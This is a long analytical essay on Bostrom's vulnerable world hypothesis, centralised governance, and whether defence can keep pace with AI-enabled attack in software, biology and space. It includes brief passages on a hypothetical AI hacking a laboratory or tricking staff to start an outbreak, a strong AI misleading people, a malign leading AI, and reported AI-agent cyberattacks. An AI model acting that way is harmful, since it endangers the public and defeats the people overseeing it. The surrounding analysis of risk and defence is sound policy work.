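Filters, coalitions and inspections all let some attacks through. A world can survive this if each attack does limited damage, or if very few actors can attack. It may not survive if one successful attack could ruin civilisation and millions of people could attempt one.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back after drawing it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

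### If nuclear weapons had been easy

In his main example, the laws of physics let anyone cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Szilard could keep quiet, but somebody else would soon have the same idea. If he explained the danger to other physicists, he would spread the idea. A government could close every physics department, but the displaced physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Nobody could collect all the glass, metal and batteries in the world. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build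 a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal.
- There is no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
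- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is another term for destroyers. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he doesn't argue that it is true.

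In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen names a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear. He also shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it. His example is a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin, inert coating. Ordinary fires can't burn there, so the inhabitants may never have seen one. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could set the sand alight. Magnesium burns hot enough to release more oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire would sustain itself and spread. The first chemists to understand the danger would also know how to start the fire.

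Nielsen argues that simple catastrophes may be possible even though nature has not produced one, because only a tiny share of the ways to arrange matter have arisen by chance, whereas someone who understands the chemistry can search for the dangerous ones.

A weapon could threaten civilisation even if it were harder to make than Szilard's imaginary bomb. Bostrom considers a weapon that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. If it were a single small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it were a pathogen that could kill billions, he expects civilisation would last only a few years. The pathogen is a weakest-link danger because one release is enough. Damage from bombs is additive, since each destroys one city, but easy bombs would still devastate civilisation because hundreds of people would each use one.

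### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world governance

Bostrom first considers measures milder than a central authority. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the idea, and controls on materials fail if the materials are widely available. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

Making people less destructive would also do little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful a new weapon will be. Suppose it lets one person kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only if the full number would have been enough to devastate it and half would not. A factor of two covers about 8% of that range, measured in orders of magnitude. In the first section's arithmetic,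 halving each member's chance of attacking nearly halves the risk, as long as successful attacks are rare. But Bostrom is worried about a world with so many potential attackers that half of them would still be more than enough to devastate civilisation.

Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against, a principle he proposed two decades before Buterin's d/acc. But if destruction still has the advantage over protection once technology is fully mature, inventing the protections first only delays the danger.

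He thinks the two remaining remedies would together be enough for most such dangers. One is policing good enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. To show how far this could go, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. If the system cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world income.

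The other remedy is global governance. If a single release of a pathogen can cause a catastrophe, a single state that doesn't police its citizens can let one happen, so policing by separate states is only as reliable as the least reliable state. Someone would have to be able to compel a state that refused. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that refused out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

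This authority may also have to exist before anyone knows which danger it will need to stop. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. Governments might have only hours to react, and Bostrom doubts that they would improvise well, given what happened in the Cold War. Both sides accepted that a nuclear war could happen at any time. Scrapping most of the weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because anyone who gained control of the system could switch it on.

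Bostrom says almost nothing about the other drawbacks of such a system, because he considers them well known, and he gives no overall verdict. For now, he suggests smaller steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Such steps would help against some biological weapons, but not against a black ball from an unexpected field.

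### Keeping dangerous abilities from spreading

Bostrom's argument is about technology in general, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI in particular often favours attackers. It could help someone design a pathogen much faster than anyone could develop and deliver a treatment, and the pathogen would be copying itself in the meantime. Power grids and water plants are much easier to attack than a web browser such as Chrome, which updates all the time. Their software often goes years without an update because the plant can't stop or the software's maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues propose letting a technology spread freely if it favours defence, and restricting it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

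Hopes for a technical defence have been compared to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s that aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete by shooting them down. Despite heavy spending, nobody managed to build a defence that could stop every missile, and the attacker kept the advantage. Wilkening's figures suggest why, since a 5% chance that the radar misses each warhead is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent defence against twenty of them. The comparison works best for dangers where each attack that gets through is a disaster. It works less well for software, because a programmer can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every machine.

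Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would track high-end AI chips and prevent smuggling, companies would protect their model weights from theft, and models would refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

None of this needs a world government. Rival great powers can agree that terrorists shouldn't have such weapons, as they did with nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single national project to win a monopoly on superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot its buildings, and rivals would attack it rather than accept permanent subordination or the risk that it lost control of its AI. Their own plan, the "Multipolar Strategy", combines these restrictions with economic competition and threats of sabotage.

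Restricting access to advanced AI reduces the number of independent actors who could cause a catastrophe. But it also limits how many lineages can have the technology, so the world may miss whatever good values the excluded ones would have brought. It also does little to stop a destroyer among the few powers that still have access.

### Catching murderers

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that protecting potential victims is better than hunting down attackers, when people can choose. But he uses murder to argue that sometimes they can't, so he would choose an approach for each danger separately.

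Murder is easier to police than the dangers that worry Bostrom. Each murder harms only a few people, so a society can survive even though the police mostly act afterwards and never catch some murderers. If one crime could kill everybody, the police would have to stop every attempt in advance, which would mean watching a great many innocent people. Kokotajlo's analogy shows that defence alone is sometimes impractical, but he uses it to justify policing that is much less intrusive than a black ball would require.

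Kokotajlo thinks the best policy for superintelligence is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time have good values. The world might cope with weaker AIs that don't. This is a lower standard than requiring every lineage to be safe, but it makes safety depend heavily on the leading AIs. He fears that if the leading AI were malign, trustworthy AIs six months behind it would lose.

Even so, he shares Buterin's dislike of building one AI hegemon and hoping it turns out well. He wants countries to govern AI development together, and says this would be a single hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He thinks such an arrangement could work even if attack generally beats defence, as he believes it does for AI.

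Noah Weinberger, a student of political science, pointed out in reply that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto the Security Council's decisions. Such a council can do only what all five will accept, so they have little to fear from it. But it couldn't restrain any of them, including the United States and China, the two it would most need to.

### How much authority

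*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compares several degrees of central control. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. They favour an international "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would later use it to halt the most advanced development, perhaps for decades. The paper also considers a much stronger form of central control, in which a US national project races ahead and then imposes American control on everyone else's AI. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of four kinds of risk. "Bad lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

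| Path | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements come from two people who strongly prefer the first row. They have little hope for defensive acceleration, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to stop. Yet they rate the risk of bad lock-in as the same under their own plan as under leaving companies mostly alone, and they think a bid for national supremacy would be worse in almost every respect.

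Taxation is a milder use of central power. Nielsen notes that Bostrom and Buterin both want people to work on protective technology but haven't found a way to make it profitable, since markets supply too little safety. He suggests that governments could tax AI companies for the harm their models do, including models they release for anyone to use.

Bostrom's argument supports a fairly narrow authority, one that suppresses acts nearly everyone condemns and settles disputes that could devastate civilisation but could leave the rest of life alone. Under what he calls "structured transparency", several independent parties would have to give permission before the surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only what the job required. This division of control resembles Buterin's three signatures and the mutually suspicious shield. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental obstacle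 to building such a system, though he doesn't say how likely anyone is to succeed. He concedes that one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would satisfy his hypothesis equally well.

### A civilisation spread across the galaxy

A few dangers might spread from anywhere to everywhere, so the distance between planets may not contain them. This weakens some people's hope that settling other planets would make such measures unnecessary. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, accepts that a second planet would protect people from an asteroid or a nuclear war, and that many star systems would protect them from an exploding star. But somebody could release self-replicating machines that hunt for life and destroy it. Strange matter, a hypothetical substance that may convert ordinary matter on contact, could spread from star to star. Vacuum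 decay would expand at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. For dangers like these, each new settlement adds a possible attacker without making anyone safer.

Sotos's formula for the survival of a civilisation applies again, with star systems in place of people. If each of 100 million systems has a one in a billion chance per century of starting such a catastrophe, the galaxy has an even chance of ruin within about 700 years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, each system's chance per century would have to be below about one in a quadrillion. Stone concludes that catastrophe is practically certain in the long run, whatever the motive, and thinks whoever starts it will most likely want to end terrible suffering somewhere in the galaxy.

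To prevent it, Stone would want a system of government that travels ahead of the settlers or with them, and that nobody can overthrow or evade. It would have to know every route to such a catastrophe, watch for it everywhere and be able to stop it. Stone remarks that this is close to a description of God and has "very authoritarian vibes". It probably couldn't be a single ruler in one place, because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Stone suggests many superintelligences that act independently but in coordination. They would have to keep the same values for billions of years without being able to consult each other.

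The conclusion that ruin is certain depends on the risk from each system never falling towards zero. If the combined risk from all systems is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance of surviving forever is 81%. Settlers might reduce the risk by learning which experiments are dangerous, or by agreeing that nobody should destroy the galaxy. They might also all run on copies of the same AI, in which case a hundred million systems would behave much like one.

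### What settlers could do to one another

Stone also estimates how likely each danger is to be real and to be able to end a galactic civilisation.

| Danger | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end the civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

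Five more, including time travel and changes to the constants of physics, have a 10% chance of being real. If the ten are independent, these guesses imply a 99.6% chance that at least one is both real and capable of ending the civilisation.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden doubted much of the list. He thinks an advanced civilisation could probably spot hostile machines and destroy them before they grew too strong. The entries for superintelligence and aliens rest on the assumption that attack beats defence in space, and he thinks the opposite is more likely. To destroy something at a great distance, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small target that can keep moving unpredictably. An attacker ten light-years away sees where the target was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive, so the attacker has to guess twenty years of movement. Stone has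 since come to think that space probably favours defence.

Finnveden also objects that societal collapse, another item on the list, doesn't obviously spread from one star to the rest. Without that item and the three that depend on attack having the advantage, Stone's guesses still give a 71% chance that at least one danger is both real and able to end the civilisation. Most of that comes from vacuum decay, which Stone put at 50%. Finnveden points out that this is the chance that vacuum decay is possible in principle. The physicists' survey behind the figure gave a much lower chance that anyone could ever trigger it. The rest comes mainly from speculative physics that Stone put at 10% for lack of a better estimate. Stone's current estimate of the chance that any such danger is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day, between 20% and 70%.

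Vacuum decay is the hardest case because dodging can protect a settlement from an enemy who wants its resources, but not from someone willing to destroy everything for no gain. Some people have suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing a short list of forbidden things. Finnveden expects very capable AI to exist long before anyone settles the galaxy, which would leave plenty of time to design such monitors. Stone is less sure that AI will come first, but thinks later, faster ships could probably overtake the first settlers and invite them to join.

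Forethought thinks the most plausible way for one actor to destroy everything is to settle far away and prepare in secret, so it wants others to demand verifiable commitments before a suspected destroyer leaves the solar system. This needs a central authority only at the point of departure, and perhaps only for as long as ships leave from one place. But the commitments would have to bind the settlers' descendants and every AI they build later, so monitors that enforce the terms would probably have to travel with the settlers. These monitors could let settlers live in almost any way they liked, but a flaw shared by all the monitors would be present in every settlement at once.

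### When the centre is the worst member

Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure. If people with a terrible ideology captured it, they might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. When there are many governments, dissidents can flee to another country, and people can compare how different countries turn out. A world government would remove both options, and the outcome would depend on that government's conduct alone.

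Central control doesn't get rid of destroyers either, since some may work for the central authority. If Bostrom's panopticon employed one officer for every 10,000 people, it would have 800,000 officers. If one person in a million is a destroyer, there is a 55% chance that at least one officer is. A single officer might not be able to do much, and Bostrom would have both AI and people watch the officers. But an authority that must recognise every way to cause a catastrophe has to keep a list of them, and the people who run the authority have the best opportunity to use that list.

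A ruler who never destroys anything may still have the wrong values. At the rates used earlier, a world of 10,000 independent actors has an expected value of 0.43, compared with 0.0001 for one ruler chosen at random. Even if destroyers were a thousand times more common, a world of about 900 actors would have an expected value of 0.03, more than 300 times that of the random ruler.

Nobody proposes to choose a ruler at random. The developers of a ruling AI would try to give it good values, so its chance of having them, $g$, could be far higher. Let $w$ be the chance that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and that only a central power could save it. Suppose that without such a power a vulnerable world loses everything, that many lineages would otherwise achieve half of what is possible, and that a single ruler achieves everything if its values are right and nothing if they are wrong.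 The ruler is then the better bet if

$$g > \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w)$$

If $w$ is 10%, people should be at least 45% sure of the ruler's values before they hand over control, but if $w$ is 90%, 5% is enough. A single ruler removes the weakest link but makes the whole outcome depend on $g$, which is a reasonable gamble only for someone who is fairly sure that the alternative is ruin.

A narrow authority is a much smaller gamble, because the lineages keep their own values and most of their resources. If it protects a vulnerable world but has a chance $c$ of turning into a tyranny in which everything is lost, it does better than having no authority whenever $c$ is smaller than $w$. Bostrom adds that refusing to build one may not avoid tyranny, since frightened governments could build something worse during a crisis. But $c$ grows with time. An authority with a 1% chance of being captured each decade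 has about a 40% chance of being captured within 500 years. The two losses also may not be equally bad. A civilisation that lost 15% of its people would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation and could still recover, whereas a captured world government with perfect surveillance might never fall.

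## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

The better ordinary defences hold up as AI improves, the less the world needs such an authority. An AI that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or help a thief exploit them. Both sides will therefore get stronger, and the outcome depends on which gains more.

### When both sides do more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that in some contests, increasing the attacker's and defender's investments in the same proportion helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

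Defence can gain on attack when both sides spend more. A defender who can afford only half a border wall gets little from it, because the attacker can walk round the end. If both sides' budgets double, the defender can finish the wall. In 1940 the German army invaded France by going round the Maginot Line, a string of forts that France had not extended along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

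They find the same pattern in the search for flaws in software. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes $D$. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, known as zero-days, so the expected number of zero-days is

$$S = A \times \left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days if each side finds two flaws, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each knows half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

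Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it. For example, an attacker can't use a flaw once the developer has fixed it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at any one.

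Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and 80% of interceptors hit. Two missiles out of ten would get through, or twenty out of a hundred. The ship can't launch enough interceptors to block every path, because they would get in one another's way and might hit friendly forces. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

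Their software model counts zero-days, which makes sense when each one does limited damage. For a weakest-link danger, where a single zero-day could ruin everyone, defence starts to win much later, because the defender has to find almost all the flaws, not just more than half. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side has found 990, the attacker still expects about ten zero-days. Even if the defender missed only one flaw, an attacker who had searched equally hard would almost certainly have found it.

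The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because its fixes cover what the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do. Variety among AI lineages can therefore help attackers, since an attacker using an unfamiliar lineage may find flaws that the defender's AI overlooks. Defenders can reduce that risk by searching with several lineages themselves.

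The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win decisively if defenders could find the great majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

### When defenders got the better AI first

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of defenders Claude Mythos Preview, a much better tool for finding flaws than attackers had. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used the launch to study how such a tool affects security.

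The treated group consists of thirteen organisations. Twelve were launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. They could use Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1, and a leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4.

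Mosk collected 177,104 publicly disclosed flaws from January 2024 to October 2026 and compared changes at the thirteen organisations with changes at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also excludes, did not change the result. A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, including security companies, chipmakers and banks. It stops in May 2026 because Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June, and some of the 26 may have been among them.

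| Outcome for firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share that attackers exploited within a month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, but could be chance |
| Share that attackers exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, but could be chance | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
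| Share that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Number that attackers exploited | Too few Chinese cases to compare reliably | No clear change |

The two figures for disclosures conflict less than they seem to. Compared with Chinese firms, disclosures were up about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, and they rose further in the summer. The comparison with non-Chinese firms covers only those two months, and its 40% is close to the Chinese comparison for the same period. Mosk also repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, which makes a long-running difference between the groups a less likely explanation for the increase.

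The extra flaws were mostly not trivial. High-impact disclosures rose about two and a half times, and flaws that can't be found without understanding what the software is meant to do rose about as much as flaws that a crash can reveal. The firms' own teams went from publishing about four flaws a month each to 32. The firms don't seem to have been releasing old reports, because the typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

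The fall in the share of flaws that attackers exploited is the most encouraging result, but it doesn't by itself show that any attacks were prevented. Suppose a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two. If it then discloses 250 and attackers still exploit two, the share falls from 2% to 0.8%, but no attack has been prevented. Mosk found something similar, with the new model finding flaws that attackers weren't using. Both before and after the launch, the thirteen organisations together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

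That may still prevent attacks later. Most of the zero-days that attackers used between April and September were probably in development before the launch, so Mosk expects any benefit to take time to appear. The evidence so far rules out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the lower exploited share "suggestive rather than established".

The number of flaws being found could also have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk found no sign of this for reported flaws, and the estimates rule out a slowdown in fixes of more than about 13%. But Anthropic said its partners found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month and hadn't yet disclosed most of them. The estimated rise in disclosures is only about 470 a month for the thirteen organisations together. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take nearly two years.

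Some of the benefit spread to firms without the model, which gained some help from independent researchers who earn bounties for reporting flaws. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the thirteen organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms.

The study has important limits. Anthropic chose large American organisations, which probably have unusually good security teams, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. Mosk also has no data on whether users installed the fixes, so the results show that new versions of software are safer, but users' computers may not be.

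### A lead that one company rationed

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, Glasswing raised $D$ while $A$ stayed roughly constant, so it doesn't test their prediction about what happens when both rise. It supports giving powerful AI to defenders first, but it isn't evidence for releasing it to everyone, because attackers would get it too. Mosk accepts that once attackers have comparable models, the result will depend on the two sides' relative capabilities.

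Glasswing is awkward for the d/acc programme because Anthropic decided whose software would become safer first. Mosk compares its exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control. Rivals might reasonably see such a policy as hostile, since it leaves their software relatively insecure. A company that wanted to limit access to its model without favouring its own side could start by using it to secure open-source code, which helps everyone who uses that code.

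Rationing gains only limited time. In tests that Mosk cites, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier. Attackers have also begun using AI to find flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack tool that the company believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google also found the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

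### Fixes that nobody installs

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that are slow to adopt new defences and points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If a hospital never updates its computers, $D$ is zero and the formula becomes $S = A$. The attacker can then use every flaw it finds, and better AI on both sides never starts to help the defender.

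A fix can increase the risk to users who don't install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and work out where the flaw was. This used to take skill and time, which gave developers some protection.

That protection is disappearing. In November 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reported that attackers were moving from prompting AI to deploying teams of AI agents. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes one system that turned patches into working attacks with no human involved. Russian-speaking hackers had used the system, called exploit_agent, in what Google considers the first fully automated cyberattack, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

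In another case, criminals broke into an organisation's cloud computing system and ran a team of AI attack agents from there. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that they carried out a mass campaign in six hours. He expects other attackers to prefer attacks that happen faster than defenders can respond.

Most organisations take much longer than six hours to respond. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a blog post, compares figures from the security companies Mandiant and Edgescan. According to Mandiant, attackers in 2018 and 2019 typically began exploiting a flaw 63 days after its fix came out. By 2023 the gap was five days, and by 2024 attackers typically began a day before the fix came out. Edgescan's figures suggest that organisations still take roughly 48 to 76 days to repair serious flaws.

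This comparison exaggerates the danger from an average flaw, because Mandiant counts only flaws that attackers exploited. In Mosk's data, attackers exploit only about 1% of flaws within three months. That share could rise if AI makes it easy to turn every patch into an attack. Mosk found that public demonstration code for attacks kept pace with disclosures but real attacks didn't, which suggests that attackers didn't have time to use every opportunity. AI agents would let them use more. Glasswing may therefore have given future attackers more ways to attack people who don't update.

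Speed also affects the chance of stopping an intruder who is already inside. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defences, each of which may detect them. In a simple version, let $r$ be the average number of times a defence raises the alarm while an attacker is getting through it. The chance of passing $n$ defences unnoticed is $e^{-rn}$. With ten defences and $r = 1$, about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. If attackers work twice as fast, $r$ falls to 0.5 and about one in 148 succeeds. The defender would then need twenty defences to restore the original odds.

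Defenders can also slow an attacker down, for example by delaying large transfers or asking a person to approve risky actions. Attackers who hurry are easier to notice. Otto reports that the new tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. If an attacker moves twice as fast but sets off alarms at twice the rate, $r$ doesn't change. Organisations where nobody is watching the alarms are in the most danger.

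An organisation that neglects its security often suffers much of the harm itself, so many of these attacks are already close to additive. But the six-hour campaign used a victim's computers to attack others, and when a power company fails, its customers lose power. Rules on updating matter most for organisations whose failures spread to others, and a society could leave many of the rest to make their own mistakes.

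### Biology

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that developing AI for defence may speed up attack. A single study is weak evidence for such an important judgement, but the four conditions help explain why biology is harder to defend than software.

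A program has a finite number of flaws, but there are too many possible pathogens for defenders to prepare a vaccine against each one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes the related point that even if defenders have a better AI for predicting how proteins behave, it may not easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker AI.

Possible pathogens far outnumber the routes into the body, since people catch most diseases through air, water, food, insects or contact. If biological defence can ever cover every point of attack, it will probably do so by protecting these routes, as air filters do.

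Clean air would have to be very widespread to do this. If a share $c$ of infections happens in places with clean air, and clean air divides transmission there by $k$, the reproduction number $R$ falls to

$$R' = R\left(1 - c + \frac{c}{k}\right)$$

Buterin guesses that ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could divide transmission by four. If a disease has an $R$ of 3 and 80% of infections happen in protected places, $R'$ is 1.2 and the outbreak still grows. At 95%, $R'$ is 0.86 and it dies out. The threshold is about 89%, so defence wins only near full coverage, as in the example of the border wall, and slow adopters can keep an epidemic going for everyone else. With an $R$ of 5, even complete coverage would leave $R'$ at 1.25, so clean air would have to be combined with tests or vaccines.

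Vaccines have to arrive quickly because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every five days and nothing slows them, 100 cases become about 6,400 in 30 days and over 100 million in 100 days. AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was already quick in the Covid pandemic. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, yet people outside trials couldn't get a fully tested mRNA vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time in between. Delivering a vaccine within a month would therefore require factories that are ready in advance and a faster way to establish safety.

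Better detection also gives defenders more time to respond. At the same rate of growth, a monitoring system ten times as sensitive raises the alarm about 17 days earlier. An attacker could reduce that benefit by releasing a pathogen in many cities at once, since each local outbreak would need its own response. Detection is most useful in places that already have protective equipment to hand out and plans for slowing transmission.

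### Strong fields and weak fields

Supporters of d/acc might hope that strong defences in some fields will make up for weak ones in others. Whether this works depends on how many fields an attacker has to pass through.

If an attacker can cause total ruin through any single field, safety depends mostly on the weakest field. Suppose that over some period the chance of ruin is 10% through biology and 1% through each of three other fields. The chance of surviving all four is about 87%. Making the other three perfectly safe raises it only to 90%, whereas halving the risk from biology alone raises it to 92%. An attacker who can choose between fields makes the imbalance worse, since stronger defences elsewhere push it towards biology. The bounty hunters in Mosk's study, though doing honest work, similarly moved to other targets when the thirteen organisations' code became harder to search profitably.

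Strong defences in one field help protect another if an attack has to pass through the first to reach the second. An AI that wanted to start an outbreak but had no laboratory would have to hack one, trick somebody who works in one or order what it needs from suppliers. If secure computers and careful suppliers stop 90% of such attempts, and clean air and vaccines stop 90% of the resulting outbreaks, only 1% of attacks succeed. The fields then work like the successive walls in Varian's city. A human biologist with a private laboratory avoids the first set of defences and succeeds 10% of the time, and an AI that owns robots might do the same. Good computer security can therefore partly replace biological defence, but only against some attackers and perhaps only for a few years.

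The self-sufficiency that Buterin recommends would help in every field, because it reduces the damage whichever route the attacker takes.

Unless developers can reliably remove or block a dangerous ability, the field with the weakest defences also limits how openly they can share a general model. *Increased Compute Efficiency* warns that letting capabilities spread in a field that favours attack, such as biotechnology, may create an unacceptable risk even if defenders have better models. One general model may be skilled at both software defence and biology, so developers may struggle to follow the argument for nonproliferation by spreading the first skill widely and restricting the second. According to Mosk, Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to find flaws, and the ability came from improvements in reasoning about code and in working independently.

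### Measurements that would settle it

It may not be useful to ask whether attack or defence has the advantage in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "offense-defense balance", including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do and how difficult attacks are. Attack can have the advantage by one of these measures while defence has it by another. People could answer narrower questions by measurement, preferably before a disaster happens.

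| Field | What to measure | What would show that defence is keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | How many flaws remain after defenders' AIs have searched | Defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add them, and zero-day attacks fall in number |
| Installing fixes | The share of hospitals, power companies and similar organisations still exposed when an AI can first exploit a fix | The share falls each year, even as attacks get faster |
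| Detecting outbreaks | Days until monitors notice a harmless genetic tracer in a city's sewage | The alarm comes while an outbreak would still be small |
| Cleaning air | Infections in towns with treated buildings, compared with similar towns | Transmission falls enough to bring $R$ below one for a severe disease |
| Making vaccines | Days from a genetic sequence to millions of tested doses | About a month |
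| Stopping drones | How many reach the target in exercises as both swarms grow | The number eventually falls |
| Resisting persuasion | How often a strong AI misleads people who have a weaker AI helping them | The protection holds as the gap between the AIs widens |

Researchers could estimate the number of flaws remaining in a program much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team's AI finds 200 flaws, another's finds 150, and 100 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 300. Together the teams have found 250, which leaves about 50. This works only if the searches are independent. Two AIs from similar lineages may both find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which would make the program look safer than it is. As a check,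 testers could hide some difficult flaws in a copy of the program and see how many each AI finds.

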